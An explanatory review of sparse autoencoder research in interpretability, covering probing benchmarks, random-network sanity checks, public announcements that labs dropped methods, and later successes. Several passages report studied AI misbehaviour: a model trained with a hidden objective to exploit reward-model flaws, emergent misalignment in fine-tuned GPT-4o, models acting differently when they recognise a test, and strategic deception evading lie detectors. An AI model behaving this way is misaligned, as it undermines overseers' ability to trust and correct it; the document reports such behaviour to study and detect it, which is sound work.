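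For example, one latent that responded to the phrase "living room" detected it in English sentences with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score dropped to 0.64. The latent did not respond to the French phrase at all, although its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not specify English.

Several results looked better for sparse autoencoders at first. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that sparse autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting misuse of biology. They used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used the highest values on 60 of their datasets, the share of datasets where sparse autoencoders won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent.

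But the baseline was still looking only at the last token. The team therefore built a linear probe that could draw on the whole prompt:

score = w₁(x₁·v) + w₂(x₂·v) + w₃(x₃·v) + …

The activations at each token are x₁, x₂, …, and v is the direction the probe detects. The weights w add up to 1, and each is proportional to e^(x·q), where q is a second learned direction that gives more weight to the tokens that matter. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, with x·q values of 2 and 0 and x·v values of 3 and −1. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, and the score is about 2.5, whereas a plain average would give 1. When the team could choose between this probe and the last-token versions, the sparse autoencoders' share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent.

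Simpler methods could also find problems in the datasets. In CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent seemed to detect bad grammar in sentences labelled as correct. The researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the votes contradicted a quarter of the labels. The researchers later found that logistic regression could also pick out mislabelled sentences, though the latent still did considerably better on them. In another dataset, they used a latent for punctuation to discover that text written by AI tended to end in a full stop and human text in a space. They found the same pattern with an ordinary probe by running it on 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where it scored highest.

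Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged that stronger baselines had overturned their own early conclusions, which favoured sparse autoencoders. They also compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in probing. Researchers had spent much of that time making the autoencoders' reconstructions more accurate.

This evidence is much broader than the harmful-requests study's, but it still covers only probing. The setup may have slightly favoured the baselines. The team used layer 20 throughout because the baselines did best there, and the model may represent some concepts more cleanly in other layers. The team also conceded that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might give probes only a mild advantage.

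### Why linear probes did so well

Linear probes, which researchers had been applying to neural networks since at least 2016, repeatedly outperformed sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the probes worked in absolute terms, because detecting harmful intent despite jailbreaks had seemed complicated. They expected that developers could already use probes in many ways to monitor models cheaply. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, also found that probes did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting deceptive behaviour, and in AxBench probes came close to the top at detecting concepts.

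Linear probes have an advantage because they are trained on labels for the property somebody wants to detect, whereas sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations accurately and sparsely. A commenter on the DeepMind post noted that the reconstruction is imperfect, so the latents hold less information than the original activations, which puts a probe on a few latents at a disadvantage. The commenter suggested a fairer test, in which the probes would predict something the model was about to do, such as refuse a request. The model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the dataset's, and a sparse autoencoder might capture the model's version better.

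However, poor labels limit how good a linear probe can be. Another commenter described experiments from 2023 in which linear probes classified very well but mostly relied on accidental correlations. The results appeared only as one figure in *Representation Engineering*, and the commenter thought in hindsight that they deserved more attention. The group had not included sparse autoencoders because the method was just emerging.

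### Does a failure count against sparse autoencoders or interpretability?

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who had used sparse autoencoders himself, disagreed with the DeepMind team about what their probing result meant. In an exchange on X that he copied into the comments, Marks asked them to imagine a perfect sparse autoencoder that split activations into understandable concepts and left nothing out. He expected that probes on a few of its latents might still not generalise much better than ordinary linear probes.

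On this view, the experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts. If it doesn't, that is a limit of interpretability in general, whatever method is used to find the concepts. Marks was still glad the team had run the experiment, but he thought there had never been a strong reason to expect interpretability to help with this task, and that researchers had often shown bad judgement in choosing what to test.

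The DeepMind researchers replied that probing was only one of their reasons. Attempts at several practical tasks had failed, and the successes seemed niche or contrived. One of the better-known successes was stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for searching text. If sparse autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, they wrote, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". They would have been satisfied if sparse autoencoders had come a close second, but such a clear gap suggested to them that the dictionaries had not found the right concepts.

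Marks agreed that some of this evidence, including poor reconstructions and latents without a clear meaning, counted against sparse autoencoders specifically. But when a simple method wins without looking inside the model, he concluded, this shows that interpretability as a whole is less necessary than people thought. He included linear probes among these methods when people use them only to classify and never examine the direction the probe finds.

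He proposed a test that would use the special feature of latents, their human-readable descriptions. A person would review the latents a classifier relies on and remove the irrelevant ones. Marks and his co-workers had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and had come to rely on gender. Removing the gender latents reduced the bias without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks said this made him less confident that the technique would succeed on harder problems, though he still thought few other methods could work without such labels. One commenter questioned how often people would have to work without labels, since anyone willing to put that much effort into interpretability could collect them instead.

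Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried something similar on a small scale. They had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then dropped the least relevant. On two of the three datasets, this raised the out-of-distribution score by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the scores had fallen when the prompts changed.

Marks is right about the sparse probes, since nobody knows how well a perfect sparse autoencoder would do on these tests. But his argument doesn't apply to the probe that Smith and colleagues trained on rebuilt activations. A perfect autoencoder would rebuild the activations exactly and that probe would lose nothing, so the 0.048 it lost comes from flaws in these particular autoencoders.

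Some evidence also suggests that probing scores reflect how good a dictionary is. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso studied L0, the average number of latents active at once. If L0 is too low or too high, a sparse autoencoder mixes related concepts. For Gemma 2 2B, probes on a few latents did best at the L0 that their method identified as correct. They concluded that most sparse autoencoders in use have too low an L0, which might explain some of the bad results. It is a weaker explanation for the results of the 113-dataset study, because Kantamneni and colleagues had noticed that a higher L0 helped and used the highest available.

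The argument from the shortage of successes is harder to assess. By March 2025, the main comparisons covered only probing, steering and unlearning, so researchers might have missed the tasks where sparse autoencoders help. But many people had worked on sparse autoencoders by then, and most of them would have been glad to find such a task. Marks granted that anyone who had counted on a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts probably had "a big update to make". He had always treated sparse autoencoders as a fancy way of clustering activations, and he thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, rough interpretability should be useful already.

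### Comparisons with random networks

Other researchers tested whether the usual measures of success could distinguish a good dictionary from a meaningless one. This test doesn't depend on choosing the right practical task.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. These models had not been trained, so they should contain no learned concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), they reported that the latents were about as interpretable as those from trained models, across layers and model sizes.

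A random network still receives real text, however, so its activations depend on the words it is given. A latent that responds to a single word could be easy to describe whether or not the network has been trained. The finding therefore means that a high average interpretability score is weak evidence that the latents reflect anything the model has learned, not that latents from trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues (2026) made the narrower point about scores when they published the work at ICLR under a new title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They recommended that researchers routinely compare their results with those from random networks and measure how abstract the latents are.

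Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial activations built from known concepts, so they could count how many the autoencoders found. They gave the autoencoders settings that matched the data. Three of the four designs reconstructed the activations well enough to explain 71 per cent of their variance, but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the concepts.

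A dictionary can produce accurate reconstructions even when it has learned the wrong concepts. Suppose the true concept is the direction (1, 0), but the dictionary contains only (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Adding 0.625 times each direction reconstructs (1, 0) exactly, even though neither direction is the concept.

The fourth design, Top-K, recovered far more of the concepts. Korznikov and colleagues suspect their simplified data explains this, because Top-K had no such advantage on a real model. Their artificial concepts also occurred independently of one another, which real ones don't. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only be harder, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, in *SynthSAEBench*, consider existing artificial tests too small and unrealistic for meaningful comparisons between designs. The 9 per cent result shows that good reconstruction can hide a failure, but it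 isn't a reliable estimate of how many concepts sparse autoencoders find in language models.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with three versions that were partly random:

- the frozen decoder has random directions in its dictionary and learns only when to use them;
- the frozen encoder has random rules for when each latent is active and learns only the directions;
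- the soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They scored each version on how well one latent could identify a concept, such as the language of a text, and on causal editing. In causal editing, researchers might swap latents for "Paris" with latents for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same. These are the results for one common design in the middle of Gemma 2 2B:

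| Version | Variance explained | Identifying a concept with one latent (0.5 is guessing) | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The abstract says that the random baselines "match" trained sparse autoencoders, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying concepts and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single version in the table comes that close on both measures. The frozen decoder's score of 0.554 on causal editing is poor, since an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. Across all the models and layers tested, the fully trained versions were significantly better in 21 of 30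 comparisons for identifying concepts and 20 of 30 for causal editing, even with only three training runs of each.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because training can still change its directions considerably. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine close to zero, but a direction that turns this far can reach a cosine of 0.6 with an initially unrelated concept. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.3 with such a concept, the causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the concept identification score from 0.659 to 0.637. These drops are small, so the loose limit explains only part of the result.

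The interpretability scores are similarly mixed. One language model wrote a description of each latent, and another used it to guess which texts activated the latent in a set of 100, half of which did. The soft-frozen version scored within a few hundredths of the fully trained one. With the frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of the latents scored above 0.7, though that is still a lot for latents whose activity follows random rules. Korznikov and colleagues point out that in a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance.

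The team's claims became narrower as the paper developed. In a summary posted with the preprint, they wrote that sparse autoencoders were "barely better than random baselines", and in its abstract they concluded that current ones "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". They also gave the 9 per cent figure there without mentioning that one design did much better. In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, they gave the same scores but said that these covered three of the four designs. They concluded only that current measures can't certify that a sparse autoencoder has learned meaningful concepts. In a revised preprint, they kept the broad abstract but ended by calling the work a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The experiments support the narrower conclusion. If a partly random dictionary scores nearly as well as a trained one on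 a test, a good score is weak evidence that the trained dictionary has learned meaningful concepts, but it may still have learned something the test can't detect.

The tests themselves may be part of the problem. Korznikov and colleagues took their concept-identification and causal-editing tests from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite introduced because most earlier work relied on measures with unclear practical relevance. Chanin later audited the suite in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeating its measurements, checking them against artificial data with known answers and testing whether they could track an autoencoder's progress during training. He concluded that researchers should stop using two of the measures. Neither is in the table, but he also found problems with noise in the others. At a later layer of Gemma 2 2B, every version that Korznikov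 and colleagues tested scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on causal editing, including the fully trained ones. A tie at that level is better evidence that the test is weak than that training makes no difference.

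## Public announcements that a method is being dropped, 2020 to 2026

Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly explained why it was moving away from sparse autoencoders, although research groups can drop a method without giving an explanation. A few other alignment groups have also explained such decisions publicly, but one published almost no evidence and another waited more than two years to explain.

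### MIRI in 2020

In 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on alignment, began looking for a new way to build AI that would be easier to align because it did not rely on the kind of training behind today's neural networks. In December 2020, its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

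Soares didn't know whether MIRI had done the research badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. But he thought progress had been too slow, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some of the staff left, some moved to other projects, and some tried to rescue the research. Soares still had some hope for the theory.

MIRI had kept this work private, so other researchers couldn't tell what it had tried or avoid the same mistakes. The announcement was more useful to donors. MIRI had spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year and said it would wait until its plans were firmer before making its case to them again. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the outcome more gently to subscribers as "less concrete progress than we expected".

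### Redwood Research's delayed explanation

Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research became seriously doubtful about mechanistic interpretability in late 2022, after the organization had worked on it for about a year. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, they described what had changed their minds, but they did not record it until 2025 and released it about five months later.

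Redwood had developed causal scrubbing, a way to score how well an explanation accounts for a network's behaviour. Explanations that people had offered over the years got unimpressive scores. Greenblatt had also tried to explain how small language models choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He picked this because it affects many of a model's predictions, whereas he thinks researchers often pick behaviour that looks easy to explain. He found a mess of small rules that adjusted one another, and could see no way to reproduce their combined effect except by training another model.

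That December, during a week's break in Redwood's training course on interpretability, Shlegeris wondered whether the subject deserved so much effort. He and Greenblatt went through possible uses for interpretability and very often found an easier way to do the same thing. When they tried to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, simple baselines beat their more sophisticated methods.

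Outsiders had to guess at some of Redwood's reasons. The critical essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* suggested that Redwood had stopped working on interpretability because it is usually better to do things without it, which was largely right. Shlegeris and Greenblatt discussed the field's value publicly in December 2023, in the written dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). One participant still considered the field "a reasonable bet" but wanted researchers to compare it with other methods.

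Shlegeris says that Redwood never published most of Greenblatt's interpretability research, so people who joined the field in 2023 couldn't learn from it. It's unclear how much they missed, because Greenblatt had studied small models with an approach he now thinks was probably wrong, and sparse autoencoders were not yet popular. But his warning about simple baselines would have applied to sparse autoencoders too.

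### What Google DeepMind's team announced in March 2025

Smith and colleagues announced that they were stopping fundamental research on sparse autoencoders "for the moment". They thought the method was unlikely to transform interpretability any time soon and might never do so. They still expected it to be useful in some situations, particularly for investigating mysterious failures, and planned to keep it as a tool.

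They only speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested". They argued that so much investment had made the most sense when people hoped the method would make everything else in interpretability easier. Since this now seemed less likely, they thought some of the effort would be better spent elsewhere.

The team called its probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". It also cited disappointing studies of probing, unlearning and steering. In an exchange that Marks copied into the comments, Nanda admitted that it was awkward to announce a general change of mind while presenting only one of the experiments behind it. He added that the team disagreed about how much weight to give that experiment.

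Smith and colleagues could imagine returning to the method if they found a particularly important and tractable line of research, or if there was significant progress on its main problems. They admitted that it was extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. They therefore encouraged some people to continue, but to focus less on reconstruction scores and more on the faults that limited the method in practical tasks. They saw promise in Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which seemed to reduce two known faults with a fairly small change to the training.

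A LessWrong curator featured the post and praised the team for reporting negative results and for changing its mind by about as much as the evidence justified.

### How Hendrycks and Hiscott retold it

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott's May 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers lacked much of that caution. They correctly wrote on the website that DeepMind researchers were deprioritising work on sparse autoencoders, but incorrectly wrote in the newsletter that Google DeepMind was deprioritising its work on mechanistic interpretability. The DeepMind team had named several interpretability topics it planned to study next, including models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length.

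Hendrycks and Hiscott did not mention in either version that the DeepMind team still found sparse autoencoders useful for some purposes or that it might return to them. They concluded that people should put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and "assume it will not work out". This went much further than the DeepMind team's conclusion, although Hendrycks and Hiscott were also considering older methods.

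### The December 2025 change of strategy

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team went much further, giving up its ambition of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and urging other researchers to join it in a more pragmatic approach. This made the AI Frontiers newsletter's description more accurate than it had been in May. But the team still studied the insides of models and did not want all ambitious work to stop.

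Under the new approach, a project needs a "North Star" (a goal that would help AGI go well) and a proxy task for measuring progress on today's models. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test, the proxy task could be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. The team warns that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could score very well and still miss strategic deception.

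The team recommends that researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something more complicated only if those fail. Researchers may also explore out of curiosity, but with a time limit, which the team tries to keep to two weeks. At the end, they look for a proxy task that would confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, the team recommends no more than one extension, with its own time limit.

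These rules come partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. The team admitted to "significant tactical errors" in 2024, when it measured progress by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed activations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given that month, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. He found practical tasks much more informative, because they showed that sparse autoencoders were better at suggesting unexpected explanations than at working with concepts researchers had already chosen.

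The DeepMind team's main example doesn't fit its advice very well. The example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. But by DeepMind's own account, that work began when Anthropic's researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work, prefers to follow his curiosity and use objective tasks mainly as a final check. DeepMind's researchers think he can work this way because he has excellent judgement and early access to new models that few people have studied. They don't expect most of their readers to be in the same position.

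In its post, the Google DeepMind team answered "Maybe?" to the objection that it was just giving up. It agreed that, strictly speaking, it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but not on making AGI safe. One reader complained in the comments that much of the field was no longer even trying to solve misalignment, and saw the new strategy as another step in that direction.

### Is this a norm?

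| Date | Group | What it moved away from | Main reason | Published evidence | What might bring it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | MIRI | A new foundation for AI, without standard neural-network training | Progress was too slow | Almost none | A successful rescue by staff still working on it |
| Late 2022, explained in 2025 | Redwood Research, as told by Shlegeris and Greenblatt | Mechanistic interpretability | Explanations scored poorly and simpler methods often worked better | Some, but not most of Greenblatt's research | None stated |
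| March 2025 | Google DeepMind's team, in the post by Smith and colleagues | Fundamental research on sparse autoencoders | Several failures on practical tasks and few clear successes | Detailed experiments, with references to other studies | An important and tractable line of research, or progress on the main flaws |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Complete reverse-engineering of networks | Disappointing progress, and better results from pragmatic work | Case studies, mostly of earlier projects | No set condition, but it would welcome a complex method that verifiably works |

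Such announcements look more like the habit of a few groups than a norm. One DeepMind team made two of the four in the table, and another DeepMind team explained in early 2025 why it had ended its BiDPO steering project. MIRI changed direction again in 2024, towards policy and public outreach. Its announcement included a history of its earlier changes, going back to about 2003, and one reader praised its "impressive epistemic humility".

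Daniel Tan published his reasons for leaving mechanistic interpretability after six months of little progress. He felt conflicted because other people were becoming more optimistic about the field. He also partly blamed himself and a lack of good mentors, which makes his departure weaker evidence about the methods.

Groups that drop a method without explanation leave so little trace that nobody can count them. Praise gives researchers some reason to announce that they are dropping a method, but that is different from expecting them to. In the podcast, Greenblatt came closer to demanding such announcements. He complained that interpretability researchers had greatly changed their goals without making this clear in public. Some had once talked about translating entire models into understandable code, and he asked whether they had "just totally given up on that dream". DeepMind's team answered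 that question for itself in December 2025.

### Benefits and risks

A detailed announcement can save other researchers a lot of work. Smith and colleagues, for instance, tried different ways to train dictionaries on chat data and recommended the easiest, so others needn't repeat the comparison. They published an informal post because they didn't think the material would suit a paper. Without that option, much of it might have stayed private, like Greenblatt's research on "is" and "was". MIRI's announcement could not help researchers this way because it contained so little about what had failed.

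Other people may copy a prominent group's decision without checking its reasons. DeepMind's interpretability team has unusual influence because Nanda also trains many newcomers, and in December the team explicitly asked others to change how they work. A student or funder might read only a summary, like the one in the AI Frontiers newsletter, and never the original post. If too many people drop a method on that basis, nobody may be left to discover that a supposedly fundamental flaw was fixable. This would be hard to prove, because the results that discouraged DeepMind's researchers could have discouraged other groups directly.

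Groups can reduce this risk by publishing their evidence and saying what would change their minds. Smith and colleagues did both, but they didn't say how much progress would be enough. They had hoped the harmful-requests task would help measure later improvements even if sparse autoencoders failed at it. They could have set a specific target on that task, such as nearly matching the linear probe on the out-of-distribution prompts, so that other researchers would know what result to aim for.

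## Whether researchers left sparse autoencoders too soon, 2025 to 2026

Researchers have left a method too soon if they cut their effort more than the evidence warrants and the method later proves useful or its main flaws prove fixable. A drop in effort isn't necessarily a mistake, because too many people may have been working on the method before, as Smith and colleagues suspected of sparse autoencoders.

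Adrià Garriga-Alonso thinks the reaction against sparse autoencoders was "an overcorrection". People had begun telling him that the method doesn't work, implying that he should work on something else. He concedes that sparse autoencoders explain only about 80 per cent of the variation in activations and that many latents make no sense. But a good portion do, and he considers the method the best attempt so far at finding the concepts a language model uses. He thinks the embarrassing results with random networks mostly show that automatic descriptions of latents are still poor, and he expects the descriptions to improve as the models that write them improve.

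He also points out that researchers can work with an imperfect dictionary if they keep track of what it misses. When they trace how a model reaches an answer, they can treat the part of the activation that the dictionary misses as a separate component. If the answer depends heavily on that component, they know not to trust the dictionary there. He suggests repairs such as letting the autoencoder look at earlier tokens before it chooses latents.

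Much of this is hope. Sparse autoencoders had not helped Garriga-Alonso's own research on small networks, which he could analyse by hand. A better test is whether anyone has since used them for something worthwhile.

### The auditing game

In March 2025, the month of DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an auditing game experiment led by Sam Marks. In an auditing game, one team builds a model with a known alignment problem and others try to find it, as the later Anthropic post *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains.

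Researchers trained a language model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws, which gave it the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, even when those scores were mistaken. Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three found the objective, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it.

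The successful teams had the training data as well as the model's weights, so the fourth team's failure doesn't show that looking inside the model made the difference. Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was a good baseline for this game. He concluded that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realised. Four teams are also a small sample, and players can't repeat the game without already knowing the answer.

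### Emergent misalignment

Early in 2025, researchers discovered that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. In one later example, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for what had changed inside the model.

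The team, at OpenAI, trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations and narrowed it down as follows:

- They compared each latent's average activity before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned answers.
- They took the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most and steered the model with each of them.
- They kept the 10 that most strongly controlled misalignment, and read the texts that activated them.

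The strongest latent, which the team named the "toxic persona" latent, responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to role-playing jailbreaks. Adding its direction made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned versions. Many of the other nine latents responded to sarcasm. These results suggest that the model learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice caused misalignment by strengthening the imitation, because a toxic or sarcastic character is more likely to give bad advice.

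The latent also gave an early warning of misalignment. When the team mixed good and bad answers in the fine-tuning data, the latent became more active with only 5 per cent bad answers. Tests of the model's behaviour found no misalignment at that level, but they did at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

Wang and colleagues described the work as "a positive update" on sparse autoencoders and wrote that they had made progress faster than with simpler methods. They were reporting their experience of the project rather than a controlled comparison. At about the same time, Anna Soligo and colleagues found a direction that suppressed emergent misalignment by taking a difference of means, a standard way to compute a steering vector. Their method didn't provide the clues about what the direction represented that a sparse autoencoder's dictionary did, and those clues seem to be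 what made the sparse autoencoder worth using.

The OpenAI team also admitted that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour and could reproduce it at will, and the fine-tuning was short, so the relevant latents were likely to stand out. When they ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 test prompts, the toxic persona latent and three latents related to sarcasm were still in the top 100. An auditor who didn't know what to look for could plausibly have read through 100 latents and noticed them.

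The finding has held up outside the company. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight models before and after fine-tuning and again found latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception. Steering with single latents made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour. The team then searched a million web documents for texts that activated these latents, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

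### Searching large collections of text

Other successes have little to do with AI safety. In early 2025, Rajiv Movva and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to suggest hypotheses about collections of text, such as why some news headlines attract more readers than others. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) explains their procedure. A sparse autoencoder turns each headline into a list of latents, and a statistical model selects the few that best predict readership. For each selected latent, a language model compares headlines that activate it with headlines that don't and describes the difference. The 2026 paper adds a way to account for other variables when selecting latents.

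*Position* reports that Movva's procedure produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using older text-analysis methods, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The same five people wrote both papers, so this is not an independent assessment.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They gave text to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and used a dictionary of 65,536 latents to record which concepts appeared in each document. To test the method, they hid 10 texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis or the rules of baseball in slang, among 990 ordinary ones. The latents revealed the combinations, while a language model that read the texts directly found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

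The team also compared Grok-4's answers with those of nine other leading models and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often. Finding such differences by prompting language models cost two to eight times as much as using the dictionary. That figure counts the text processed but excludes the cost of training the dictionary, which someone else had already paid. A laboratory that had to train its own might save nothing until it had used the dictionary many times.

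Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, who had both signed DeepMind's announcement, were among the five people who did this work. But they used the latents to sort text, much of it written by other models, and not to learn what the reading model was computing. This can work even if the latents are just a convenient way of grouping documents.

### Known and unknown concepts

*Position* proposes a simple way to reconcile these results with the failures. Sparse autoencoders lost on tasks where somebody had named the concept in advance and wanted to detect it, steer towards it or remove knowledge of it. They did well when the task was to find the concept, as when Wang and colleagues found sarcasm without being told to look for it.

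There are good reasons to expect sparse autoencoders to be more useful for discovering concepts than for detecting known ones. A researcher who can name a concept can usually collect labelled examples or write a prompt, so the autoencoder's dictionary of candidate concepts helps most when the researcher doesn't know what to look for. Mistakes also matter less in a search. A latent that misses half the headlines about protests would be a poor detector, but a researcher can still take the idea from it, label the headlines properly and check whether protests attract readers.

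This safeguard catches false leads but not omissions, because a concept missing from the dictionary never gets checked. *Position* also drew its distinction after the results were known, so the later successes of Vetter and of Jiang support that distinction better than the examples it was based on.

Whether discovery is worth the effort is a separate question. *Position* acknowledges that some people think the most important problems involve known concepts. In the discussion of DeepMind's announcement, Marks guessed that only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value comes from finding unanticipated problems. He hoped for more from supervising a model's reasoning in cases where no data can isolate the part that matters. For instance, a model might tell people what it believes or what it expects them to believe, and both produce the same answers whenever people are right.

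Earlier in the same discussion, one of the DeepMind researchers wrote that it was still unclear whether sparse autoencoders were better at suggesting hypotheses than techniques that use fewer resources and don't look inside the model. Jiang and colleagues have since answered this for some kinds of text analysis, but the question is still open for explaining why a model misbehaves.

### Did researchers really leave?

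DeepMind's team and Lee Sharkey's group both gave up on sparse autoencoders. Sharkey's group, which had helped introduce the method in 2022, began decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations. According to agarriga, the group left because of its theoretical views about what concepts in these models are, so it was hardly following a fashion.

But work on sparse autoencoders never stopped. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a free collection of dictionaries for its newer Gemma 3 models, the same month its interpretability team urged others to try simpler methods first. ICML 2026 accepted both *Position* and the paper by Jiang and colleagues. Researchers outside interpretability have also taken an interest. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) builds on the method and cites several uses of it to generate hypotheses in social science. *A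 Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026) cites several recent studies of sparse autoencoders, though citations show only that people still discuss a method, not how many work on it.

The failures have also been fairly persistent. Several groups found them independently in probing, steering and unlearning. Choosing better latents has improved steering, but prompting still works better. Absorption is the clearest example of a fixable flaw. It occurs when a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some examples because a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" if another latent already represents snakes. Matryoshka sparse autoencoders reduce this problem. That would be evidence that researchers left too soon if the improved autoencoders also beat simple methods at tasks such as detecting harmful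 requests, but nobody seems to have shown that they do.

DeepMind's decision therefore doesn't look premature so far. Smith and colleagues had listed auditing and hypothesis generation among the "signs of life", so the later successes came mostly where they had predicted. Garriga-Alonso has a better case against those who shortened that careful verdict to "sparse autoencoders don't work". An idea can also return in a different form, as using consistency instead of labels did after the critique of contrast-consistent search.

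### The dispute over full reverse-engineering

The debate over sparse autoencoders is part of a larger one about whether researchers should still try to understand neural networks completely. Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on sparse autoencoders for GPT-4, argued that they should in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he wrote in a personal capacity in December 2025.

Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each value gives a small, possibly misleading clue, while a debugger shows at once which assumptions were wrong. He also thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working, which matters because future systems may differ greatly from current ones.

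He argues that good tests for ambitious work do exist. For instance, researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their written explanations and measure how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised, so there is plenty of room to measure improvement. He sees the difficulty as social, because a result that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an older one, which gives people little reason to do the extra work.

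Gao's main evidence of progress is a comparison with a well-known 2022 study of how a small model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". That explanation involved over two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but they trained new models with very few connections rather than explaining an existing one. Gao guesses that the technique will extend to existing models. If it does, that would vindicate the goal of full understanding, but not sparse autoencoders, which are a different way of pursuing it.

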